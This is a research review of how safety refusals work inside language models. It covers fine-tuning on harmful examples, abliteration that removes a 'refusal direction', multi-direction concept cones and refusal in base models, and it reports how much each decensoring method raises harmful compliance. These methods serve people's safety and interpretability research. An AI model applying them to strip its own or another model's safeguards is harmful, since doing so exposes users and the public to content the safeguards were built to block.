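If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, removing it only requires changing those tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the opening tokens, because that was where the examples differed most from what the model would have written.

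They also tested the reverse by penalizing large changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For the Gemma model, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is good evidence that refusal in these two models depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. The penalty is only useful as a safeguard when a company runs the fine-tuning itself, since someone who has the weights can leave it out.

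The view also predicts that refusals will survive removal only where an apology is still the most likely start to a response, and that more training will leave fewer of them. The subject of a request should not in itself affect whether a refusal survives. A fully decensored model should behave as its base model would have.

The last prediction is only roughly correct. After six updates, the Llama chat model gave harmful answers to 87.9% of requests, well above the 68.6% for its base model, which had never learned to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning evidently teaches compliance as well as removing the layer of refusal. Some of the gap may arise because the base model is worse at answering questions in general. Either way, some failures to comply would remain even if a removal method undid all of post-training.

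The word "deep" is also ambiguous. "A few tokens deep" describes where in a reply the safety training shows, not how much of the network the training changed. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then worked 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and supplying 40 worked 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The model's refusals now reached far into the reply, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them fairly easily, though in several cases less completely than before.

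Later work suggests that even the shallowness in tokens depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version, which suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. Its predictions differed from those of an unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, and most around the decision.

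*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in a harmful reply and read the model's internal state there. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful content from harmless. So the model's internal state still contains information about harm long after the reply's opening, even if that information no longer leads to a refusal.

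The 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* argues that studies of selected models are compatible with the shallow view but do not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

### How repeated openings could produce a single direction

Qi and colleagues' argument is about words, whereas abliteration removes a direction inside the model. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) connects the two by arguing that one direction carries refusals about subjects as different as fraud and weapons partly because the refusals in the training data keep starting with the same word.

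The argument begins at the model's last layer, where the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state with a vector for that token. Let w_r be the vector for the token that opens a training refusal, and let p_k be the probability that the model currently gives to token k. Training on that opening pushes the final internal state in the direction

w_r − Σ p_k w_k

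This pushes towards the refusal token and away from the tokens the model would otherwise have favoured. If every training refusal opens with "I", then w_r is the same for every request. The second term varies between requests, but unless it outweighs or cancels the first, all the examples push in roughly the same direction. Many such pushes would shift harmful requests away from harmless ones along a common line, and the refusal direction measures that shift.

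Labunets uses the stable rank to measure how concentrated the pushes are. The stable rank of a table of numbers is the sum of its squared entries divided by the squared strength of its strongest single direction. It equals 1 when every row lies along one line, and it grows as the rows spread evenly over more directions.

The relevant table has one row for each training refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 marking the token that opens that refusal and 0 everywhere else. Each row contains a single 1, so the squared entries add up to the number of refusals, N. Rows with different openings never overlap, so the strongest direction belongs to the commonest opening, and its squared strength is simply the number of refusals that use it. If c_k is the number that open with token k, then

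stable rank = N / max c_k

If 100 refusals all open the same way, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If they are split as evenly as possible among eight openings, four openings start 13 refusals each and four start 12 each, so the stable rank is 100/13, or about 7.7. The stable rank depends on this balance as well as on the number of openings. If one of the eight started 93 refusals and the other seven started one each, the stable rank would be only 100/93, or about 1.08.

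Llama-2-7B-Chat's most common refusal openings, "I cannot" and "I apologize", share their first word. If at least 96.1% of its refusals begin with "I", the formula gives a stable rank of at most 1.04. This bound describes the model's output rather than the data Meta trained it on, but the data are unlikely to be much more varied.

The formula covers only the targets at the end of the network, but the refusal direction acts in the middle. So Labunets measured how the training signal changes as it passes back through OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. With more varied openings, the stable rank of the signal also rose in the middle layers, where it was about twice as high as in the last layer.

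OLMo's developers also published versions from successive stages of training, so Labunets could look for when the refusal direction appears. The base model refused little, and removing its supposed refusal direction changed almost nothing. After the first stage of post-training, removing the direction did reduce refusals. This fits the thin-layer view, although Labunets notes that the base model could have some form of refusal that this method does not detect.

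A simulated training step on refusals moved the model's internal states along the refusal direction, while a step on compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. The strongest axis of these simulated changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so repeated openings explain much, but far from all, of the direction.

In the most direct test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, each used equally often. Labunets trained each copy until it refused about 60% of the questions, then removed its refusal direction. Refusal fell less in copies with more varied openings. Over the whole course of training, the largest fall was 55 percentage points for the copy with eight openings and 37.5 points for the copy with 16.

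The experiment used only 40 questions, so the 17.5-point difference amounts to seven questions. The copies needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, so variety was not the only thing that changed. Labunets also looked only at the first token of each refusal, found the direction on the same questions used for the test, and did not try removing several directions at once. Varied openings might protect a model against an edit that removes one direction but not against one that removes five. Labunets considers variety alone unlikely to be a complete defence.

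Even so, the result gives the thin-layer view an explanation it lacked for why some refusals survive decensoring. If the main direction largely reflects the usual opening of a refusal, then the refusals that survive its removal should be those that start differently.

### Stock phrases and reasons

A typical refusal combines a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches a model. They trained base models on 256 refusals mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions, using versions of the refusals that had only the statement, only the explanation, or both. Then they gave the models harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo.

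| Training replies (Llama-3.1-8B) | Complied with harmful requests (two test sets) | Complied with harmless look-alikes (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

The model learned from reasons alone to refuse nearly all the harmful requests, and it wrongly refused far fewer harmless ones. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which did badly in Sokhansanj's comparison of judges. But Kim and Kim found that its labels for the harmless requests agreed well with human labels, and results from a second judge, GPT-5.1, supported the overall trend on safety.

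The stock statement seems to tie refusal to alarming words. Kim and Kim looked at which words in a harmless request most affected the start of the reply. These words carried the meaning of the request in only seven of 79 cases for the model trained on both the stock statement and the reasons, compared with 78 for the model trained on the reasons alone.

In another experiment, the researchers added the statement only to training replies to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". The other replies contained only reasons. When the chosen word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. When another word was chosen, compliance with those requests was 88% or 90%.

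Some of the refusals of harmless requests come from repeating the same words in training, even when those words are friendly. When every training reply opened with "Thank you for asking!" followed by the reasons for refusing, compliance on the two sets of harmless look-alikes was 44% and 46%, barely better than with a standard apology. Using fifteen differently worded refusal statements raised compliance to 55% on both sets, still lower than with reasons alone.

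Kim and Kim made a base model refuse reliably with only 256 examples, which supports the thin-layer view because it suggests that the base model needed little changing. But their models trained on reasons alone refused harmful requests without any stock opening, which counts against the view because it shows that post-training can teach more than a habitual first phrase. They measured false refusals and did not decensor their models, so it remains open whether refusals learned from reasons would be harder to remove.

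### Safety that harmless training erased

A clear case of refusal as a thin layer comes from a method that hardly uses refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts with an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which complies with most harmful requests. The paper trains probes to tell harmful from harmless content in the model's internal states, then trains the model so that the probes classify its states as harmless. The method keeps updating the probes as the model changes, because otherwise the model learns to give harmful answers that the probes don't detect.

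The resulting model was much safer, but it openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often it reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about a weapon with a recipe, or produced garbled text.

The researchers then tried to undo this training in two ways, abliteration and further fine-tuning on 400 conversations, and did the same to the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. A judge scored replies to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The researchers made several probe-trained versions of this Llama model, and the table shows the one that scored lowest before abliteration:

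| Harmfulness score | Ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before abliteration | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| After abliteration | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless conversations | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| After fine-tuning with 20% harmful conversations | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The starting scores differ slightly because the two tests used different versions of the judge. Abliteration destroyed the ordinary model's safety but barely affected the probe-trained model. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless conversations left the ordinary model safe but wiped out the probe-trained model's safety. Three other probe-trained versions also lost their safety to harmless fine-tuning, with one version's score rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

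The researchers suggest that probe training made only a small change to an abliterated model, and that further training overrode it. They did not test this explanation, but it is a clear example of the thin-layer view, in which the underlying model is compliant and safety is a small addition.

If the ordinary model's refusals were an equally thin layer over a compliant base model, harmless fine-tuning should have removed them too, but it had no measurable effect. Perhaps Meta's post-training was much more extensive, in which case "thin" is a matter of degree. The results also show that a safeguard can resist one removal method and fail under another, so surviving abliteration does not prove that a safeguard is deeply embedded. Abliteration may have failed here because it works by finding whatever produces refusals, and the model it failed on produced almost none.

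### Why some subjects would keep more refusals

This view is weakest at explaining why refusals survive more often on some subjects than on others. In the GLM model that Shi and colleagues abliterated, refusals about violence survived about four times as often as those about illegal goods. If refusal amounts to a tendency to start with an apology, weakening that tendency should reduce refusals on both subjects about equally, because the apology is the same whether the request concerns violence or counterfeit goods. A removal that missed requests at random would not produce such a gap either.

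Defenders of the view can reply that the layer, though thin everywhere, may be thicker for some subjects than for others. Developers presumably train harder on some subjects, and a removal of fixed strength would then leave more refusals on those. The original GLM model refused nearly everything in both categories, but that doesn't rule out a difference, because a model can score 100% whether it is barely or overwhelmingly inclined to refuse. The difference appears only when that inclination is weakened.

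There is some evidence for this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports how much harmless fine-tuning damaged the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on each subject. Refusals held up worst for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with every harmless dataset tried. The GLM model, three years newer and decensored in a different way, likewise kept no refusals about cybercrime and few about nonviolent crime. Companies would plausibly train most heavily against violent and sexual content, since it embarrasses them most visibly.

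*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, also points to post-training. Refusal behaviour stayed stable across sizes and generations within each developer's family of models, which suggests that the developer's training choices matter more than network design. The models protected some demographic groups better than others. The audit favours the explanation that safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly prominent kinds of harm, but notes that model behaviour alone cannot confirm this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* notes that uneven pretraining data could produce the same pattern as uneven safety training.

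Kim and Kim's experiment with chosen words shows that the mechanism is at least possible. Changing the training replies for one word changed how often the model refused requests containing it, but had little effect on refusals for most of the other words. A refusal layer learned from a few hundred examples can therefore vary by subject.

The wording of refusals, as well as their number, might affect which ones survive. Labunets's results suggest that refusals with unusual openings survive better, and models often answer requests about self-harm by expressing worry instead of saying "I cannot". Shi and colleagues' model kept the most refusals on a test set that features self-harm heavily. Sorting the surviving refusals by their opening words would be a simple way to check this.

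As it stands, the reply can fit any result, because whichever subject's refusals survive, one can say afterwards that developers must have trained on that subject more. Testing it would require knowing the amount of training in advance, either from a model whose safety training data is public or by training copies of one base model with different amounts of data on each subject and then decensoring them all in the same way. If the subjects with the most examples kept the most refusals, the thin-layer view would have explained the strongest evidence against it. If violence still stood out when every subject had the same number of examples, something other than the quantity of safety training would have to explain it.

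## The view that refusal is spread over many directions and layers

Other researchers think some refusals survive because abliteration removes only one of the directions that produce refusal. On this view, the removed direction accounts for most of a model's refusals, and other directions, some of them in other layers, produce the ones that survive. This would explain why refusals survive more often on some subjects, since refusals on those subjects may depend more on the directions that abliteration missed.

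### How a second direction could leave a residue

Suppose a model has two refusal directions at right angles, a and b, and refuses whenever the components of its internal state along them add up to more than 4.

| Request about | Along a | Along b | Total before | Total after removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Violence | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

The original model refuses both requests, so its behaviour doesn't show that they differ. Removing a leaves only the request about violence above the threshold. Removing b instead would leave both totals at 6, so the model would still refuse both requests and b would look irrelevant to refusal.

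If this is what happens in real models, removing b as well should end the remaining refusals. Shi and colleagues tried something similar in GLM-5.3-Flash, where no single group of weights accounted for refusal. They fitted edits to the subjects on which the model still refused most. Removing more directions did not steadily reduce refusals, so this simple explanation doesn't fit that model well.

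### Concept cones

Subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, yields one direction at each place in the network, even if several directions there affect refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead started from a random direction and adjusted it until it met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

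They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these conditions, which they call concept cones. A cone of N dimensions starts from N directions at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The definition excludes negative values because adding −b₁ would make refusal less likely.

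Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. To check each cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and measured how well removing each one worked. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. Five is therefore only a rough limit on the number of refusal directions.

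Removing any one direction in a good cone ends most refusals, even though the edit doesn't target the others. This is nearly the opposite of what would happen if the other directions kept causing refusals after one was removed. The invented model behaves this way if its threshold is 8 and a request produces a component of 5 along each of a and b. The total is 10, so the model refuses. Removing either a or b leaves a total of 5, below the threshold. Removing a direction between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), leaves the state (0.8, −0.6), with a total of only 0.2. Removing any one of infinitely many directions is therefore enough to stop the refusal here. Some refusals survive a removal only if what remains can still reach the threshold.

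Removing one direction can also affect another at right angles to it. Removing a direction v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered state. If a later layer writes along r only when the state has a large component along v, removing v earlier will also weaken the component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, and on 128 harmful requests, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

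They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other direction and the model's internal state unchanged in every layer. They searched for directions that nearly met this standard and found several whose removal still made models answer harmful requests, though each new direction was generally less effective than the one before. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, removing several of these directions together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual direction. Removing several average-difference directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

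This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal in that model, because removing directions that hardly affect one another had a cumulative effect. However, the researchers tested joint removal on only one small model. They also trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

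### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a question makes no sense or requires an ability they lack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these refusals use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. It computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of request, taken from four public test sets, by comparing each kind with harmless requests.

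Seven kinds concern safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other four are incomplete requests, which leave out information needed to answer them; indeterminate requests, which are too ambiguous to answer; unsupported requests, such as asking a text model to transcribe audio; and humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with a body or a past.

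In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were nearly the same, at 0.92, while the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error cannot explain such differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had an average cosine similarity above 0.95. The 11 directions formed two clusters, one containing the seven safety and policy kinds and the other containing the remaining four.

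The researchers then removed one direction, derived from safety requests, from three models and counted the remaining refusals. The table also gives the cosine between each kind's direction and the direction for general safety requests in Gemma. That general safety direction may differ somewhat from the one they removed.

| Kind of request | Cosine with general safety (Gemma) | Still refused: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
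|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Safety concerns in context | 0.66 | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Over-refusal test set | 0.63 | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Indeterminate | 0.31 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 0.30 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
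| Humanizing | 0.23 | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 34% | 11% | 15% |

If refusals survive because an edit misses their direction, the kinds of refusal whose directions are least like the removed one should survive most often. In Gemma, the four kinds with cosine similarities to the removed direction of 0.31 or less survived at rates of 34% to 45%, and the seven with similarities of 0.51 or more survived at rates of at most 15%. The pattern does not hold within the group of four, where refusals of incomplete requests had the lowest similarity but survived least often. Llama also kept 43% of refusals in one of the safety categories.

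The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the researchers tested all three models on requests that Gemma had refused before the edit. Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of these requests before they were edited, so the figures measure their refusal rates after the edit but not how much the edit changed those rates.

Many of the surviving refusals may also be sensible answers. If a user asks a text model to transcribe a recording, the model is right to reply that it can't. In a check on 450 other replies, Joad and colleagues' judge agreed well with human readers overall, but it sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal when the readers disagreed with each other. An edit that stopped a model from asking what an incomplete question meant would make the model less useful and do little to reduce censorship.

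Joad and colleagues therefore give good evidence that refusing for different reasons involves different directions, but much less evidence about why refusals of harmful requests survive. Refusals of hate speech fell to between 0% and 11% in their three models, compared with 48% for hate, harassment and discrimination in GLM-5.3-Flash.

The directions might also reflect the subjects of the requests, since different kinds of requests tend to cover different subjects. To test this, the researchers rewrote requests to call for a different kind of refusal while keeping the same subject, and recomputed the directions. They added each new direction to Gemma's internal state and gave the model 50 harmful requests. In one case, they rewrote safety requests as requests for something the model could not do, and adding the resulting direction raised the number of replies citing the model's limitations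 from six to 26. Three of the other five rewritings had small effects of the intended kind, and two had none. The directions evidently carry some information about the reason for refusing, but the test does not rule out that subject matter also influences them.

### A shared core and specialised features

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 must have something in common. Joad and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Khindkar and Povarova used to find features in Gemma-2-9B. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) defines a sparse autoencoder as a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct a model's internal state while keeping most of its own units inactive. It approximates the state h as a sum of features:

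h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k

Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activity z. On any given input, z is zero for nearly all features. The Gemma autoencoder has 16,384 features per layer, and about 90 are typically active at once in the layer that Khindkar and Povarova studied. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

For each of the 11 kinds, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. The researchers call these a shared core of refusal features.

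The remaining features were specific to one or a few kinds. Some were active on requests to transcribe audio, and others accompanied legal disclaimers or short replies such as "I don't understand". In one layer, 43 features appeared only on the list for incomplete requests, while three appeared only on the list for hate speech.

The size of the overlap may be misleading. A list of 1,000 features is very long when only about 90 are active at once. Many of the listed features may rarely be active on any of these requests, and lists could share such features for reasons unrelated to refusal. Some of the shared features also seem to change meaning. A language model labeled one of them "commissioned public-harm communications" when given all the data, but as a request for an unsupported format when given only the unsupported requests.

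The researchers also tested whether the top features affect behaviour. For each kind, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features and added the result to the model's internal state. At the greatest strength they reported, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful requests and 65% to 100% of harmless ones, while adding random features had much weaker effects. The top features therefore influence refusal, although this doesn't show that every kind relies on the same ones.

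Better evidence for a common component comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which controlled for subject and wording. The study used 213 sets of four closely matched requests to compare refusing because the model lacks the knowledge with refusing because an answer would be unsafe. For example, one request might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and another for that of a real person, which it shouldn't reveal. Each had a counterpart that the model could properly answer. For each type of refusal, the researchers subtracted the model's state on the answerable request from its state on the refused one, then averaged the differences.

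In six models, the two resulting directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. This is a large overlap, since two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.75 each have a component of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94, along the line midway between them, and only about 0.35 at right angles to it. The cosines are also much higher than the 0.13 to 0.31 that Joad and colleagues found between general safety refusals and the four non-safety kinds. The studies used different requests and layers, but the contrast suggests that some of the distance between Joad and colleagues' directions came from differences in subject and wording.

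Son and colleagues also found that the part specific to each type of refusal became prominent only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely, while the difference between the two directions separated words about law and privacy from words about uncertainty or availability. They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that earlier layers determine that the model will refuse and later layers supply the grounds. So refusal is spread over layers to some extent, but the last layers mostly add the reason given. Son and colleagues tested behaviour only by adding directions, not by removing them, so their results do not show that deleting the shared part would end both types of refusal.

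### Evidence for a single control

Joad and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence against the idea that the directions play different roles in refusal. They added each of the 11 directions to the models' internal states and measured how often the models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones (over-refusal). At the main strength they used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. They concluded that all the directions work like a single control for refusal.

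It is hard to compare the directions when the model refuses nearly everything, but results at lower strengths partly support the conclusion. At strength 30, the direction for crime made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for indeterminate requests needed strength 60 for a similar effect (98% and 71%). These two directions therefore offer much the same trade-off, but at different strengths. The direction for professional advice did worse, since at strength 30 it made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests but also 82% of harmless ones.

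The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. When the researchers added the humanizing direction to Gemma, every sampled refusal cited the model's limitations, even though the requests were harmful. When they added the general safety direction, every sampled refusal cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in the other two models, where even the humanizing direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

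These results are compatible with the view that several directions contribute to refusal. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, moving the internal state 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other. A large enough movement along either can then trigger refusal, whichever one the model normally uses. Adding a direction shows that it can cause refusal, but does not show which refusals would remain after removing it.

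In Gemma, removing a direction built from a single kind of request ended at most about 14% of refusals across all 11 kinds. Joad and colleagues report that removing one direction built from all 11 kinds ended 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma, and they take this as evidence of a substantial common component.

Their detailed results support a weaker claim. The 87% for Qwen matches the result for a direction built from a single safety dataset, and the other two figures match the best results among five samples selected in another way. When the researchers drew equally from all 11 kinds, the resulting direction ended an average of only 27% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model and sample size. The most effective direction in Gemma ended 97% of refusals based on safety or content policy but left about 60% of the non-safety refusals. Joad and colleagues did not find a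 direction that suppressed most refusals of every kind.

The results also show that a poor choice of direction can easily make refusal look distributed. In Gemma, of two directions built from different selections of requests in the same safety dataset, one ended 2% of refusals and the other 76%. Someone who had tried only the first might have concluded that no single direction controls refusal in that model.

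### Whether many directions exist, matter or need removing

Researchers who call refusal multi-dimensional may mean that many directions related to refusal exist, that a model needs many of them to refuse, or that ending refusal requires removing many of them. The first claim can be true without the others. As Young points out, finding many dimensions in a model's representation of refusal does not establish that one must remove many directions.

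The evidence that many directions exist is strong. Joad et al., Wollschläger et al. and Son et al. all found distinct directions, using different methods and several families of models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) adds that internal states vary along more dimensions when models mistakenly refuse harmless requests than when they refuse harmful ones. But variation alone does not show that all those dimensions affect behaviour.

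The evidence is mixed on whether a model needs many directions to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing nearly independent directions weakens refusal, which supports the idea that it does. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports evidence against it: two methods for picking out the most relevant neurons chose sets that overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet either set was enough to install refusal in a model. If several routes can each produce refusal, the model may not need any particular one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits the thin-layer view better, because the refusal direction in the small model it studied broke down into several features, but only the one that wrote the opening word of the refusal carried the causal effect.

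Whether ending refusal requires removing many directions seems to depend on the model and the kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that could reliably both cause and suppress refusal. For safety refusals in two models, with three and eight billion parameters, that number was one. Different methods found different directions that worked about equally well. This is evidence that these models have many refusal directions but that removing one is enough.

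Wang and colleagues got a different result when they instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even removing five directions did not reliably end these refusals. In Llama it had little effect, and in Qwen it also made many replies incoherent. Such refusals might be spread over more than five directions, but the method of finding the directions may also be at fault. The researchers derived them from written refusals and acceptances instead of from harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, these directions also failed to suppress refusals of harmful requests, which a single safety direction did suppress.

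Some models seem to need more than one direction removed, even for harmful requests. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing five directions from two Qwen models could end more refusals than removing one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a more extreme case in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, where removing the most effective single direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing another direction ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the model produce incoherent text. The paper concludes that refusal in GPT-OSS-20B is distributed, though the failure of a few single directions does not show that removing several would succeed.

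For most of the models that researchers have tested, one well-chosen direction is enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests. Other directions may account for the refusals that remain, but so may later layers, which can partly compensate for an edit. Separate directions also don't easily explain the gap between violence and illegal goods in GLM-5.3-Flash, because Hadetskyi and colleagues found nearly identical directions for those two subjects in five other models. To show that separate directions cause the gap, researchers would need to find a direction in GLM-5.3-Flash that supports refusals about violence much more than those about illegal goods, and then close the gap by removing it as well.

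## The view that refusal has its roots in pretraining data

Many base models refuse requests, although the thin-layer view assumes they have no tendency to do so. Some researchers conclude that post-training strengthens a behaviour that pretraining has already taught. Pretraining text contains many exchanges in which one person asks for something harmful and another declines. A model trained to predict that text can learn which requests people usually refuse, and that a character called an assistant is especially likely to refuse. If pretraining does teach refusal, a decensored model might keep refusing because decensoring removed only what post-training had added.

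### Base models that refuse

In 2024, researchers ran the first systematic test of this view. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, these base models already refused 48% of the harmful requests, and they refused 3% of a set of harmless ones. Post-training raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 90% in the chat versions and left the rate for harmless ones at 3%.

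Because a base model only continues text, the researchers had to present each request as a conversation that stopped where the assistant's reply would begin. When they used Google's chat format, Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so they changed the labels slightly. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on the format of the conversation it is given.

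Arditi and colleagues wrote in the same year that base models do not refuse harmful requests. A difference in prompts probably explains the apparent contradiction. Their claim may well be true when the prompt is a bare question, but a model given a labelled conversation is much more likely to answer or refuse.

Newer base models vary widely. Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, gave 200 harmful requests to the base and post-trained versions of three models:

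| Model | Base version refused | Post-trained version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

Post-training nearly tripled Ministral's refusal rate but could add only 2.5 percentage points to Qwen's. On a different set of harmful requests, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 48% for base Llama 3 8B and 35% for base Qwen 2.5 7B. It also reports 16% for Mistral 7B, but a later experiment in the paper used an instruction-tuned Mistral, so that figure may not describe a base model. The small OLMo base model that Labunets studied rarely refused.

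### The refusal direction before post-training

If post-training builds on something learned in pretraining, base models should show signs of it. Arditi and colleagues tested this in four base models by taking the refusal direction from each one's chat version and comparing it with the base model's internal states. The cosine similarity was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues suggested that safety training repurposes an existing representation instead of creating one.

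This result shows that harmful and harmless requests already differ along the direction, but not that the difference makes a base model refuse. A direction that represented danger and had no link to refusal would produce the same result. The 2024 test of base models tested which was true by removing and adding the direction. Removing it from the Gemma and Qwen base models ended nearly all their refusals, whether the researchers had computed it from the base model or from the chat version. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests to more than 88% and made the base models refuse harmless requests too.

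Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that post-training changes more than this suggests. They computed one refusal direction from each base model and another from its post-trained version, and the two differed. The post-trained direction worked in the base model, but the base direction had only a limited effect in the post-trained model. By contrast, a direction for whether a statement is true was very similar before and after post-training and transferred well.

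An invented example with two-entry states shows that these findings are compatible. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and the base model's average state on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones is (3, 4). In the base model, harmful requests then lie on average 3 units further along the chat model's direction, so that direction separates the two kinds of request. But the base model's own direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the chat model's. Adding 5 units of it to the chat model's state moves that state only 3 units towards refusal, and 4 units in a direction that the chat model may not use for refusing.

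Much of the change seems to happen early in post-training. In the OLMo models that Labunets examined, the refusal direction after the first stage of post-training was already closely aligned with the final chat model's. But removing it at that stage reduced refusals much less than removing it at later stages. The later stages therefore seem to have made refusal depend more on a direction that had already formed.

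Yu and colleagues searched each base model for a small group of neurons instead of a direction. They wanted the model to refuse when they switched off all the other neurons of the same type, and to comply when they switched off the group. The groups they found contained less than 1% of the neurons they searched. Switching off a group cut the refusal rate to between 0% and 0.63%. The share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer rose from 48% to 91% in Llama 3 and from 33% to 89% in Qwen 2.5. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

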